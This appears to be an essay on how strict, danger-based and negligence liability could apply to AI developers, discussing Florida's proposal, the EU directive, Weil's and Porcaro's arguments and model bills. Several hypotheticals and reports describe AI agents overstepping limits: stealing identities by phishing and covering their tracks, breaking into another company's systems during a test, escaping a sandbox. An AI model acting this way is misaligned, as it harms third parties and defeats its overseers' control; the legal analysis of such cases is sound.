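On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a proposal to let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. Practical control is central to the proposal. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), it could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including companies with practical control over its "design, training, deployment or safety settings". They could face fines, payments to victims and a court-appointed monitor. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that Florida could suspend their business in the state.

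CBS News gives the same list of powers but joins them with "and" instead of "or". With "or", the developer of an open-weight model would be covered indefinitely because it once controlled the training, whereas with "and" it would probably stop being covered once it no longer controlled how people deploy the copies or set their safeguards. The word "distributes" could even cover a website that only stores the model's files for download.

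It is not yet clear whether Uthmeier's proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes would impose strict liability. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that the legislation had not been drafted when he announced it, and CBS News expects legislators to consider it next March at the earliest, unless the state calls a special session. His office also did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, and Uthmeier told reporters that his office was looking into how aware OpenAI's executives were of what its chatbot did. If the final bill requires such awareness, liability would not be strict, and practical control would only determine which companies prosecutors can charge. Florida's civil lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, is separate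 and alleges that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety.

### A step-by-step test

The following test is a synthesis of these four approaches. No court or legislature has adopted it. A court would ask:

1. Which of the developer's powers could have changed, limited or stopped the behaviour that caused this harm?
2. Did the developer use that power, or merely hold it?
3. Did it hold the power continuously, up to the time of the harm?
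4. Could it have seen this kind of harm coming, or stopped it in time?
5. Who else held the same power?

Under the Parliament's definition, almost any influence counts as control. Starting from the particular harm avoids this problem. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong patient's operation because the hospital's database contained the wrong name. The developer influences the agent in many ways, but perhaps none of its powers would have let it catch this error.

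A developer's control should count as significant if it holds a power, even if it never uses it, as in the EU directive and in employment cases. If only use counted, a developer could avoid liability by never switching on its filters. But the developer must be able to use the power in practice, so a licence it cannot enforce would not count. Whether it used the power still matters when a court divides the loss. A developer that deliberately loosened a filter to please customers should bear more of the loss than one whose customer switched the filter off.

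Requiring continuous control excludes developers who controlled only training, whom the "or" version of Florida's proposal might include. Continuous control does not mean constant supervision. A developer that updates its model only twice a year still has continuous control if it could update the model on any day.

To decide whether a developer's control is significant, a court would ask only whether the developer could have reduced how often this kind of harm occurs by any use of its powers, including running fewer agents or giving them less access. A developer that took every reasonable precaution might still meet this test. Asking whether the developer could have foreseen or stopped the harm would bring the test close to negligence, where a court asks whether a reasonable developer would have done more. Whether a power could reduce harm depends partly on when the developer can use it.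 If an agent can empty a bank account in four seconds, an off switch is useless, but a spending limit set in advance would work.

A developer's control is significant if the developer held a relevant power until the harm occurred and could have used it to make such harm rarer. If someone else held the same power, that affects who finally pays but would not defeat the victim's claim. A court or legislature would still have to decide whether the system is risky enough for strict liability.

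### Five setups

The table applies the test to one invented harm in each setup.

| Setup | Harm | Developer's relevant powers | Who else could have prevented it | Significant control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Tells a parent to give a child ten times the safe dose of a medicine | Training, instructions, filters | The parent, by checking the dose | Yes |
| Hosted agent in a customer's accounts | Emails a patient's file to the wrong person | Training, confirmation steps, limits on tools | The clinic, through permissions and approvals | Yes, but shared |
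| Customer-tuned hosted model | Stops telling patients with dangerous symptoms to go to hospital | Checks on tuned copies, filters, shut-off | The company that tuned it | Borderline |
| Open-weight model | A modified copy helps a thief break into a shop's computers | None over that copy | Whoever runs the copy | No |
| Internal deployment | An agent under test damages another company's server | All of them | Usually nobody | Yes |

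The hosted chatbot case seems simple because the developer controls every part of the system that produced the answer. People ask dosing questions because they don't know the answer, although this parent could have read the label. Under the EU directive, the child could claim for the injury, and recommending a tenfold overdose might well count as an obvious malfunction.

The result is less certain if the user means to do harm. Florida's investigators concluded that the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and the busiest times on campus. OpenAI had much more control over ChatGPT's answers than over the crime. It could have trained the model to refuse such questions or added a filter to block them. Refusing might not have prevented the shooting, since anyone can find out when a campus is busy, but that is a question of causation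 rather than control. Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI should have alerted the police to the questions. To do so, it would have had to recognise the danger in those messages soon enough for the police to act, and the company says it has to balance safety against privacy.

For the agent in the clinic's accounts, the result depends on why it sent the file to the wrong person. If the agent confused two patients with similar names, the developer could have trained it to check, or made it ask before sending medical files. If the clinic had turned off a confirmation step that the developer supplied, the clinic had the better chance to prevent the mistake. The Expert Group's approach would probably hold the developer liable in the first case and the clinic in the second, if it applied to such agents at all. The EU directive would give the patient little help in either case, because it covers the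 destruction or corruption of personal data but not its disclosure. The patient might still have a claim under data protection law.

The customer-tuned model is the hardest of the five. Suppose a company that sells software to dentists fine-tunes a hosted model to give shorter answers, and the tuned copy stops telling people with a swollen face and trouble breathing to go to hospital. The developer could have shut the copy off but did not know anything was wrong with it. If a standard safety check on every tuned copy would have revealed the change, the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm, and its control was significant. If only a dentist would have recognised the symptoms as dangerous, the software company was much better placed than the developer to foresee the harm.

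Under the EU directive, a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service "authorises or consents to" the modification, so the tuned copy apparently stays within its control. Someone who substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's liability if the modification happens outside the original manufacturer's control, so this rule apparently would not cover the software company. The software company could still count as a manufacturer for another reason, such as selling the tuned model under its own name. The patient might then be able to claim from both companies.

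An open-weight developer has no power over the thief's copy, so it fails the first step of the test. The EU directive is less clear. The developer arguably has the "ability to supply" updates because it can publish a safer version, even though it cannot install that version on anyone else's computer. On a broad reading, the developer could be liable for failing to publish a necessary safety update, even if a thief would have ignored the update. A narrower and more sensible reading would require the ability to get updates to the copy in question. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

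A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for others holds the powers that the original developer gave up, so it may have significant control over a model it did not train. If the original developer also sells hosted access, it has significant control over the copies it hosts but not over the copies others download. Whether this distinction would reward developers for giving up control is a separate question.

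Internal deployment gives the developer the most control, even if a contractor sets up the test network and shares responsibility. Legal coverage is weak, though. The EU directive covers products that a company makes for its own use, but only after they enter service "in the Union". If a developer tests a model only in California and the model damages a computer in Germany, the developer could argue that it never put the model into service in the EU.

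### When the answers conflict

Some hosted models limit one of the developer's powers but not the others. For instance, a hospital may insist that the developer keep no logs of its patients' conversations. The developer can still filter and retrain the model, so it has significant control over dangerous answers, but it may have little control over a fraud that would be visible only in weeks of stored messages. A court could treat the developer as still holding a power it gave up for its own convenience, but that would be hard to justify if the hospital had a good reason to demand privacy.

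A customer may want to stay on an old version of a model because its software depends on that version, even after the developer has released a safer one. The developer could retire the old version, so it still has control over its use. But the customer knowingly refused the safer version, which is a reason for the customer to bear a larger share of the loss.

In the gym case, Anthropic would probably have had significant control if the decision to cancel the stranger's booking came from its hosted model. A court would still have to decide how much of the loss to assign to the makers of OpenClaw, the user and the booking company, each of whom could also have prevented the cancellation.

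### Dividing the loss when several parties have control

Suppose an agent's mistake injures a patient, causing €600,000 of damage, and a court finds that the developer had 70% of the control over the risk and the clinic had 30%. If both count as operators of a high-risk system, the Expert Group and the Parliament would handle the patient's claim differently.

Under the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' approach, only the developer is strictly liable. It pays the whole €600,000 and may then try to recover some of it from the clinic. This is simple, and each company knows whether to buy insurance. But a company with 51% of the control is strictly liable while one with 49% is not, and if the developer is bankrupt, the patient has to prove that the clinic was at fault. The group recognised the uncertainty and wanted legislatures to specify in advance which operator is liable. For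 highly automated cars, it suggested that this be the provider that runs the system and enters the car in a national register. AI agents generally have no such register.

The European Parliament's draft would have let the patient claim the full €600,000 from either company. If the clinic paid, it could recover €420,000 from the developer, in line with their degrees of control, but only after the patient had been fully compensated. If one company could not pay its share, the other would cover the shortfall. This protects the patient, but a small clinic might end up paying the full amount for a risk it mostly did not control. The draft would have reduced this danger by requiring both kinds of operator to carry insurance. The EU directive also lets a victim claim the full amount from any company liable under it, and leaves the division between companies mainly to national law.

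None of these rules includes a formula for measuring degrees of control. One possibility is to compare how much of the risk each party could have removed. In the case of the misdirected file, suppose an automatic check by the developer would stop 60% of such errors, and a rule requiring clinic staff to approve every email would stop 90%. If the loss is divided in proportion, the developer bears 40% and the clinic 60%.

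But approving every email would defeat the purpose of buying an agent. If the clinic could realistically approve only those with unusual attachments, and this would stop 30% of the errors, the developer's share rises to two-thirds. The division therefore depends heavily on which precautions a court considers practical. Calabresi and Hirschoff hoped to spare courts this sort of calculation, but courts would still have to do it in disputes between companies.

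Contracts can undo a division of liability between a developer and its customers. The European Union's directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, and the Parliament's draft had a similar rule. Neither generally stops a developer from requiring its customers to reimburse it. The Parliament only asked the Commission to consider whether the law should restrict liability exclusions in contracts between businesses. A large developer with thousands of small customers could therefore pay victims and then pass most of the cost to those customers. If a legislature wants control to determine who finally bears the cost, it will have to limit these reimbursement clauses too.

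## The case for tying strict liability to danger instead

Under a control test, a developer avoids strict liability in what may be the worst case. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and two years later someone uses a copy to make one. The company has no power over that copy, so it lacks significant control. Some legal scholars think liability should depend on the danger instead. They think a company that creates a serious risk that care cannot remove should pay for the resulting harm, whoever is running the model.

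### When careful development is still dangerous

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued since 2024 for tying strict liability to danger. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil identifies two gaps in American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts have little room to award punitive damages.

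*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) illustrates the problem with negligence using an SUV that runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It generally won't ask whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer followed well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built a model with such abilities when people knew so little about making it safe.

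The argument for tying strict liability to control relies on a similar point, that courts rarely ask whether a developer should run fewer agents. Weil applies this point to the earlier decision of whether to build a model at all, which every developer makes, including one that later gives the weights away.

Weil concedes that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would significantly extend existing law, but thinks it fits the reasoning behind the category. The proposal also depends on courts accepting that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil adds two more kinds of harm that damages cannot cover: disasters that stop the legal system from working, and disasters too expensive to insure, such as the deaths of a million people. Strict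 liability alone would therefore be weakest against the harms that most justify it, so Weil also wants larger punitive damages in cases that courts can still hear.

Weil has also helped design a narrower rule that does not require extreme danger. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals strangers' identities with phishing emails and covers its tracks. Under Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the tort depended on a state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had the one the court would infer in a person who acted the same way, though the developer could rebut this.

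The bill is closer to vicarious liability than to the strict liability rule for blasting, and Weil's description does not limit it to hosted models. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Those two aims may need different rules, since an agent can steal identities without being abnormally dangerous.

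### Nuclear power, hosting companies and escaped software

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) compares AI with nuclear energy, which Congress opened to private companies in 1954, before anyone fully understood how much harm it could do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear operator must buy insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every licensed operator pays a share, up to a limit. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", victims have to prove only that the accident caused their losses. Henson proposes a similar arrangement for AI.

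The comparison helps answer who could afford to pay. Suppose ten developers each bought $1 billion of insurance and agreed to contribute up to $500 million towards any larger disaster. The victims of any one developer could then collect up to $6 billion. That is more than a small company could pay alone, but far too little for a million deaths.

But Henson's main example is much more ordinary software, a tool that hospitals widely used to decide which patients should receive extra care. It favoured White patients over Black patients. Henson applies the Second Restatement's six factors and concludes that using the tool was arguably abnormally dangerous. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the comparison to blasting, because a hospital could have compared the tool's results by race, and if this had revealed the bias, reasonable care might have removed much of the risk.

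In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) concentrates on hacking. Models are getting better at exploiting security flaws, and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect, so Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field where research changes quickly. Under Porcaro's proposal, a victim might be able to recover the full loss from either the company that hosts the model or the person who uses it.

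Control still matters in choosing the defendant, because a court that finds an activity abnormally dangerous must also decide who is carrying it on. Weil would hold the developer liable, because the activity is developing the model. Porcaro would hold liable whoever was running or using the model when the harm occurred, so a company that published the weights but hosted nothing might not be liable.

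In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai suggests that the best facts for a lawsuit would involve a company that means to keep software in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, but loses control of it. This is the closest match to the water that escaped from Rylands's reservoir. Desai adds that a plaintiff could use as evidence Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, in which the company described at length the extraordinary risks that its models could pose.

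### Does a serious risk remain despite care?

None of this helps a plaintiff in court unless frontier AI satisfies section 20 of the Third Restatement, which first requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk that reasonable care cannot remove.

Anthropic's filing would help to show that the risk was foreseeable, but it is weaker evidence of how likely the harm is or whether care could prevent it. Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, likely or not, since investors may sue over one they left out. Henson favours strict liability partly because AI is so unpredictable that its harms are almost impossible to foresee, but section 20 requires a foreseeable risk. These are consistent only if a developer can foresee the general kind of harm but not how it will happen.

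Some of the examples suggest carelessness. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Porcaro calls this "a perfect example", but also describes the test as having few safeguards. If better safeguards would have prevented the break-in, negligence already covers it. Posner rejected strict liability for the leaking tank car on the same ground. A better example would be an agent that escaped from a test that competent outsiders had reviewed and found adequate.

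Deliberate misuse is a separate difficulty, because a terrorist is not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of very dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, a 1985 case against a gun maker, Oregon's Supreme Court emphasised that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from improper use. On this reasoning, the developer in the virus example would probably escape strict liability under existing law. An agent that attacks a hospital while doing an innocent task fits section 20 much better, because nobody has misused it.

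Courts would also have to decide how large the risk is, and experts disagree widely about this. Weil considers such disagreement a reason to prefer liability over regulation, because a regulator has to estimate the danger in advance, whereas liability costs a developer more only if its models cause more harm. This is true once strict liability is in force, but under section 20 a judge must first find a highly significant risk and so would face the same disagreement. A legislature could avoid this by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous.

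### Can something that a billion people use be uncommon?

Section 20 also excludes activities in common usage, and more than a billion people use AI. Under the Second Restatement, common usage was one of six factors. Ramakrishnan stresses that under the Third, it rules out strict liability however dangerous the activity is.

Whether an activity counts as common depends largely on how a court describes it. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is common, but only a few companies can train a model that finds and exploits flaws in every major operating system. Weil's argument is about those companies. However, the Restatement's official comments treat power lines and gas mains as common, even if one company runs them all, because they reach most people's homes. A developer that hosts a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people could argue that its activity is common for the same reason.

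Desai replies that "rogue AI" is not available to most people. That is true, but no developer sets out to supply a rogue agent. The rogue agent may be the same model that millions of customers use, behaving badly on one occasion. Running that model is a common activity. Losing control of it is uncommon, but that is the accident, and almost any activity would be uncommon if defined by its accidents. Driving is common even though driving into a river is not. Desai's reply is stronger for a model that the developer has never released, or for an unusual kind of test.

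The plaintiff's case also gets harder over time. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread, and cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that open models from China would match the latest hacking abilities of the company's models within a year and a half. If so, the first developer with such a model might be strictly liable, while the twentieth would not be, even though the risk to the public had grown.

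Supporters of strict liability have a good answer to this, but it requires changing the law. Henson would drop the common-usage factor for AI, along with the factor of whether an activity suits its location. Shavell's finding that other countries do not limit strict liability to uncommon activities suggests that the law can work without the common-usage factor.

### The limit to physical harm

Section 20 covers only injury and property damage, which Porcaro acknowledges is an obstacle because hacking mostly leads to stolen data and financial loss. Henson accepts this limit and would apply strict liability only to harm to people, land and personal property.

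Because of this limit, section 20 may cover one break-in but not another that is otherwise identical. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies because surgeons cannot operate, section 20 could apply. It probably would not apply if the agent copied every patient's records and left the computers running, although the hospital was just as exposed. Porcaro thinks courts might stretch the rule, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm, and notes that state legislatures could change it.

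At present, the cases that satisfy one of section 20's conditions tend to fail another. Some of the lawsuits that Desai lists involve physical harm. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that this led to her death. But ChatGPT is in very common use, and bad medical advice is not the risk that leads people to compare AI with dynamite. The break-ins that Porcaro describes are unusual and alarming, but they compromised data and injured no one.

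### Which abilities are dangerous enough?

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises scholars who would apply strict liability, the rule for dynamite users and lion tamers, to all harm caused by AI. Weil and Henson do not go that far. A more limited version of their view would apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave harm from ordinary abilities, such as sending emails quickly, to negligence law.

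Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw this line. An AI model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear how a court should treat one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, and Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law already accounts for this by requiring more care and a better justification from the developer of the more dangerous model.

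The ability to find flaws is also useful to the people who repair them. Weil responds that the government should subsidise beneficial kinds of AI development and still make developers pay for harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem. Suppose a developer receives a $100 million grant. It keeps the money whether or not its model helps a security engineer test some code, but it has to pay if the supposed engineer turns out to be a thief, so it has reason to make the model refuse. To correct this, the government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answers in particular circumstances, which would be very hard to administer.

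This objection is strongest for abilities that many people need for honest work. It is weaker against a rule limited to disasters, because a developer would not be strictly liable for a single theft. Such a rule needs a definition of disaster, which legislatures can write but courts are poorly placed to create.

### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI published a model bill for US states. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous, so a court would not need to apply section 20. It makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

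- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- serious injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The infrastructure category has no minimum cost and does not require physical damage, so it covers some of the harm that section 20 leaves out.

The bill's findings state that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), also argues that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. That is a weaker argument for strict liability, because negligence already applies to careless companies. The institute's point about evidence is better, since victims cannot see the design and safety decisions developers make in private.

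Under the bill, deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models can be added up over twelve months, even if they result from separate events. A chatbot with a billion users would reach the limit if it caused 100 deaths in a year, or one for every ten million users. The bill could therefore cover a hundred unrelated cases of bad medical advice, as well as the engineered pandemic that the institute warns about. A family relying on this rule would have to prove that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths that year, which might be harder than proving negligence in their own case.

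The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training has a different weakness, because the model that causes the harm can fall below it. The institute's summary describes the threshold as a property of the model, but the bill applies it to the developer. A company is a frontier developer if it has ever carried out a training run above the threshold and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model.

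Suppose two companies each train an equally capable model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and only the first has ever carried out a run above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. If both models cause the same disaster, only the first company is strictly liable under the bill's wording. The difference between the bill's wording and the summary's would matter a good deal if developers learned to train their best models below the threshold, because only the bill's would still cover those models if the company had crossed the threshold once. Neither would cover a new company that trained a dangerous model below the threshold.

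Under the bill, a frontier model must also be capable of causing catastrophic harm. This condition adds almost nothing after a disaster, because a model that has caused such harm was evidently capable of it. The bill therefore identifies danger mostly by how large the developer's training runs were and how much harm resulted.

Liability extends along the "chain of development". If one frontier developer trains a model and another improves it, a victim can collect the full loss from either, and the two can then divide the loss according to how much each contributed. Deployers, cloud companies, users and universities are exempt unless they are affiliated with a developer in the chain. A small company that fine-tunes the model and removes its safeguards is also exempt, as long as it has never carried out a training run above the threshold. All of them could still be liable under other laws.

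The bill also voids contracts that require anyone else to reimburse a frontier developer, which closes the gap in the EU directive. But it may go too far, because read literally it would also void the developer's liability insurance, which is a contract to reimburse the developer. A state that adopted the bill would presumably want to add an exception for insurers, especially if it agreed with Henson that insurance is essential.

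The bill makes developers of open-weight models strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release, even if someone else has modified the model. Neither limit applies to hosted models, so the bill seems somewhat more lenient towards developers that give up control. However, a separate clause makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, and the bill does not specify whether a victim could rely on that clause after five years.

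Control also appears elsewhere in the bill's definitions. A company that "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model can count as its developer, but the "or" means that control is not required. The bill also covers parent companies and affiliates with day-to-day authority over developing or releasing models. That authority is control over a company's decisions, and covering it prevents a developer from avoiding liability by putting its models in a subsidiary. Liability under the bill does not depend on whether the developer could have stopped the model when the harm occurred.

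### Where danger and control give different answers

The table compares a rule based only on significant control with one based only on danger. The second rule treats the developer as the party responsible for the danger, as Weil and the ARCH Act do.

| Case | Developer strictly liable under control alone? | Developer strictly liable under danger alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted spelling checker changes a word in a contract | Yes | No |
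| Hosted agent shuts down a power grid during an innocent task | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model helps a terrorist make a virus | No | Yes |
| Thieves steal a dangerous model and use it to attack hospitals | No | Yes |
| Small open-weight translation model mistranslates a menu | No | No |

The best argument for tying strict liability to control already requires a substantial risk that remains after reasonable care, so there is no serious disagreement about the spelling checker or a hosted chatbot that occasionally gives a wrong opening time. The open-weight and stolen models are test cases for the remaining dispute, which is whether a developer should also have to control a dangerous model to be strictly liable for the harm it causes.

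Supporters of a danger test can argue that liability would change a company's decision to release a model. This is a reply to the objection, open to supporters of a control requirement, that liability would not change what existing copies do. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would earn a company $300 million but carry a 2% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion. A company that had to pay for all of the harm would keep the weights private or make the model safer first, while a company that was not liable would publish. A liable company with only $10 billion would also publish, because its expected loss would be at most $200 million. Henson's shared insurance would help, but only if each developer's premiums reflected the risk of its own releases.

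The stolen model is a harder case for the danger test because the developer never chose to let the thieves have it. If security was poor, the victims may have a claim in negligence. But if the developer took every reasonable precaution and a hostile government stole the weights anyway, the developer would be liable only because it had built a model that others wanted to steal. Weil's argument supports that result, since theft is one of the risks of building such a model. Courts seem unlikely to agree, however, because they have been reluctant to hold gun sellers strictly liable for crimes committed with their guns.

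The two approaches can also make different companies liable. If a cloud company hosts a dangerous open-weight model that somebody else trained, a control test would make the cloud company liable, and Porcaro would probably hold it liable too. The ARCH Act exempts the cloud company and makes the original developer pay, even if the cloud company ignored a week of warnings. Victims would then have to sue the cloud company for negligence or under some other law.

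## The case for requiring proof of a defect or of negligence

Under either a control test or a danger test, a developer can be held liable even if its model was as safe as anyone could make it and nobody at the company was careless. Many lawyers think that goes too far. Some would hold a developer liable only if its product was defective, and others only if its people failed to take reasonable care. These two positions are close because American courts usually decide whether a design is defective by asking much the same questions as in a negligence case.

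### How courts decide that a design is defective

Section 402A of the Second Restatement, which dates from 1965, strongly influenced strict product liability in the United States. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that it made manufacturers liable for products an ordinary consumer would consider unreasonably dangerous, even if they had taken all reasonable care. This standard for danger is called the consumer-expectations test. Most cases at the time involved defects that no consumer would expect, such as a hairline crack that made a soft-drink bottle explode.

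Later plaintiffs increasingly complained about products that had been built as designed. Consumer expectations are less helpful in those cases, since few drivers have any view on how a fuel tank should behave in a crash. Most courts now use some form of the risk-utility test, weighing a design's benefits against its risks. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design would have cost.

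The test for a defective design is nearly the same as Judge Hand's formula for negligence. If an agent lacks a confirmation step that would cost less than the losses it would prevent, the developer is negligent and the design is probably defective too. If the step would cost more, the developer is probably not liable under either test.

The burden of proof can still make a difference. In California, once the victim shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Third Restatement of 1998 places a much heavier burden on victims, who must identify a reasonable alternative design. With an AI model, that could mean showing that different training data or another filter would have prevented the harm, which few victims could afford. Sharkey notes that most courts have not adopted this requirement.

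The consumer-expectations test is stricter because it does not weigh costs. A chatbot that urges a child to kill himself fails it, whatever a fix would have cost. But the test gives bystanders little protection. After a bomber used fertiliser to destroy a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, victims sued the fertiliser's manufacturer. Ramakrishnan cites the appeals court's ruling against them, which relied on their failure to show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. If a criminal used an AI agent to attack a hospital, the hospital might lose a suit against the developer for the same reason, since the agent did what its user expected.

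### Is a chatbot a product?

None of these tests applies unless the model is a product, and American courts have only begun to decide whether it is. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot that her fourteen-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. It treated the chatbot as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

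Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, a Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. In 2023, a federal judge in California held that some design features of social media platforms could be products, while a state judge there held that such platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed.

To decide whether something is a product, courts have traditionally asked whether it is tangible and whether the seller is really providing a service. Sharkey would ask instead whether it exposes society to grave and widespread harm, and argues that the scale of AI's potential harm is enough to make it a product. She points out that product law has adapted before, to the car and then to mass production. But scale alone does not separate products from services, because banks and airlines provide services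 and can also harm many people.

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi doubts that an AI system is a product when teams of people continually manage and service it. If courts agree, control could count against strict liability. The more a developer updates and supervises its model, the more the model looks like a service, and courts have long refused to apply strict product liability to services. Under the EU's product liability directive, by contrast, the power to supply updates keeps the manufacturer responsible for longer. Sharkey partly answers the service argument by noting that American manufacturers of ordinary products also have duties after a sale, including a duty to warn about risks they discover later, so continuing to work on a product does not turn it into a service.

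### Bills that would settle the question

Legislatures could declare that AI systems are products. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do so nationwide. A victim could recover from a developer by proving careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. Liability for such a defect would be strict, applying even if the developer took "all possible care".

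It is unclear how strict the bill's strict liability would be in practice. The bill requires victims who allege a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. But the clause refers to the careless-design route while using the language of the strict liability route, so a court would have to decide whether the requirement covers both. If it does, most claims about a model's design would look much like negligence claims.

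A deployer would normally leave the case once the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would take its place as defendant. A small clinic that buys a hosted agent from a foreign start-up could therefore face the whole claim.

A deployer would also be liable as a developer if it made a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function or design that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated when the product left its control. For example, a company that licensed a model for drafting letters and retrained it to advise patients on doses of medicine would be liable if the original developer could not have anticipated the change. The original developer would avoid strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm.

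This rule protects an open-weight developer less than a control test would, because losing control of the model would not end the developer's liability. It is widely known in the industry that users remove safeguards from open models, so a developer could hardly call that unexpected.

The bill covers financial and reputational harm, which section 20 of the Third Restatement leaves out. However, only individuals and government lawyers could sue under it, so a company apparently could not sue if an AI agent broke into its servers. Strict liability under the bill also requires a defect at the time of "sale or distribution", which poorly fits a model that a developer is only testing.

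New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, is stricter towards chatbots. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would classify chatbots as consumer products and require providers to ensure that using one "does not cause injury to a user". Providers could be liable even if they took all reasonable care. The duty covers businesses that make chatbots available as well as developers, so a shop with a customer-service bot could be liable for a model it cannot retrain. As quoted, the duty contains no reference to a defect, and it covers injuries to users but not to other people. One committee approved the bill by five votes to one, with one abstention, and in mid-November it was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

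The most detailed text is the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states. It treats the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless the developer proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Substantial alteration does not include routine fine-tuning or any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. Unlike the institute's other model bill, the ARCH Act, it does not require a catastrophe.

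The bill keeps the existing defect tests but adds factors for courts to weigh, including human control. A court would ask whether the model gave people a real chance to understand, direct and override what it did, in time to prevent the harm. An off switch that nobody could use in practice would not protect the developer from liability. Under a control test, a developer is strictly liable if it had enough power over the system, whereas under this bill too little human control is evidence of a defect. For example, an agent that emptied a bank account in four seconds might be defective because nobody could have stopped it in time.

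Courts would also consider how thoroughly and independently the developer tested the model before release. The developer would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and if it failed to produce them, a court could assume they would have counted against it. These rules address a common complaint about defect claims, that victims cannot see what happened inside the company. A supporter of strict liability could reply that the victim must still pay lawyers and experts to explain the records. That reply is weaker for an open-weight model, since outside researchers can test the same weights and the developer has no usage logs to withhold, though its records of testing before release may still be secret.

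### When a safety filter fails

The strictest part of product liability covers manufacturing defects, which are departures from a product's intended design. With AI, this definition can give opposite results depending on what counts as the intended design. If the design is the set of weights, every faithful copy matches it, so a harmful answer is not a manufacturing defect. If the design is what the developer meant the model to do, almost every harmful answer is a manufacturing defect.

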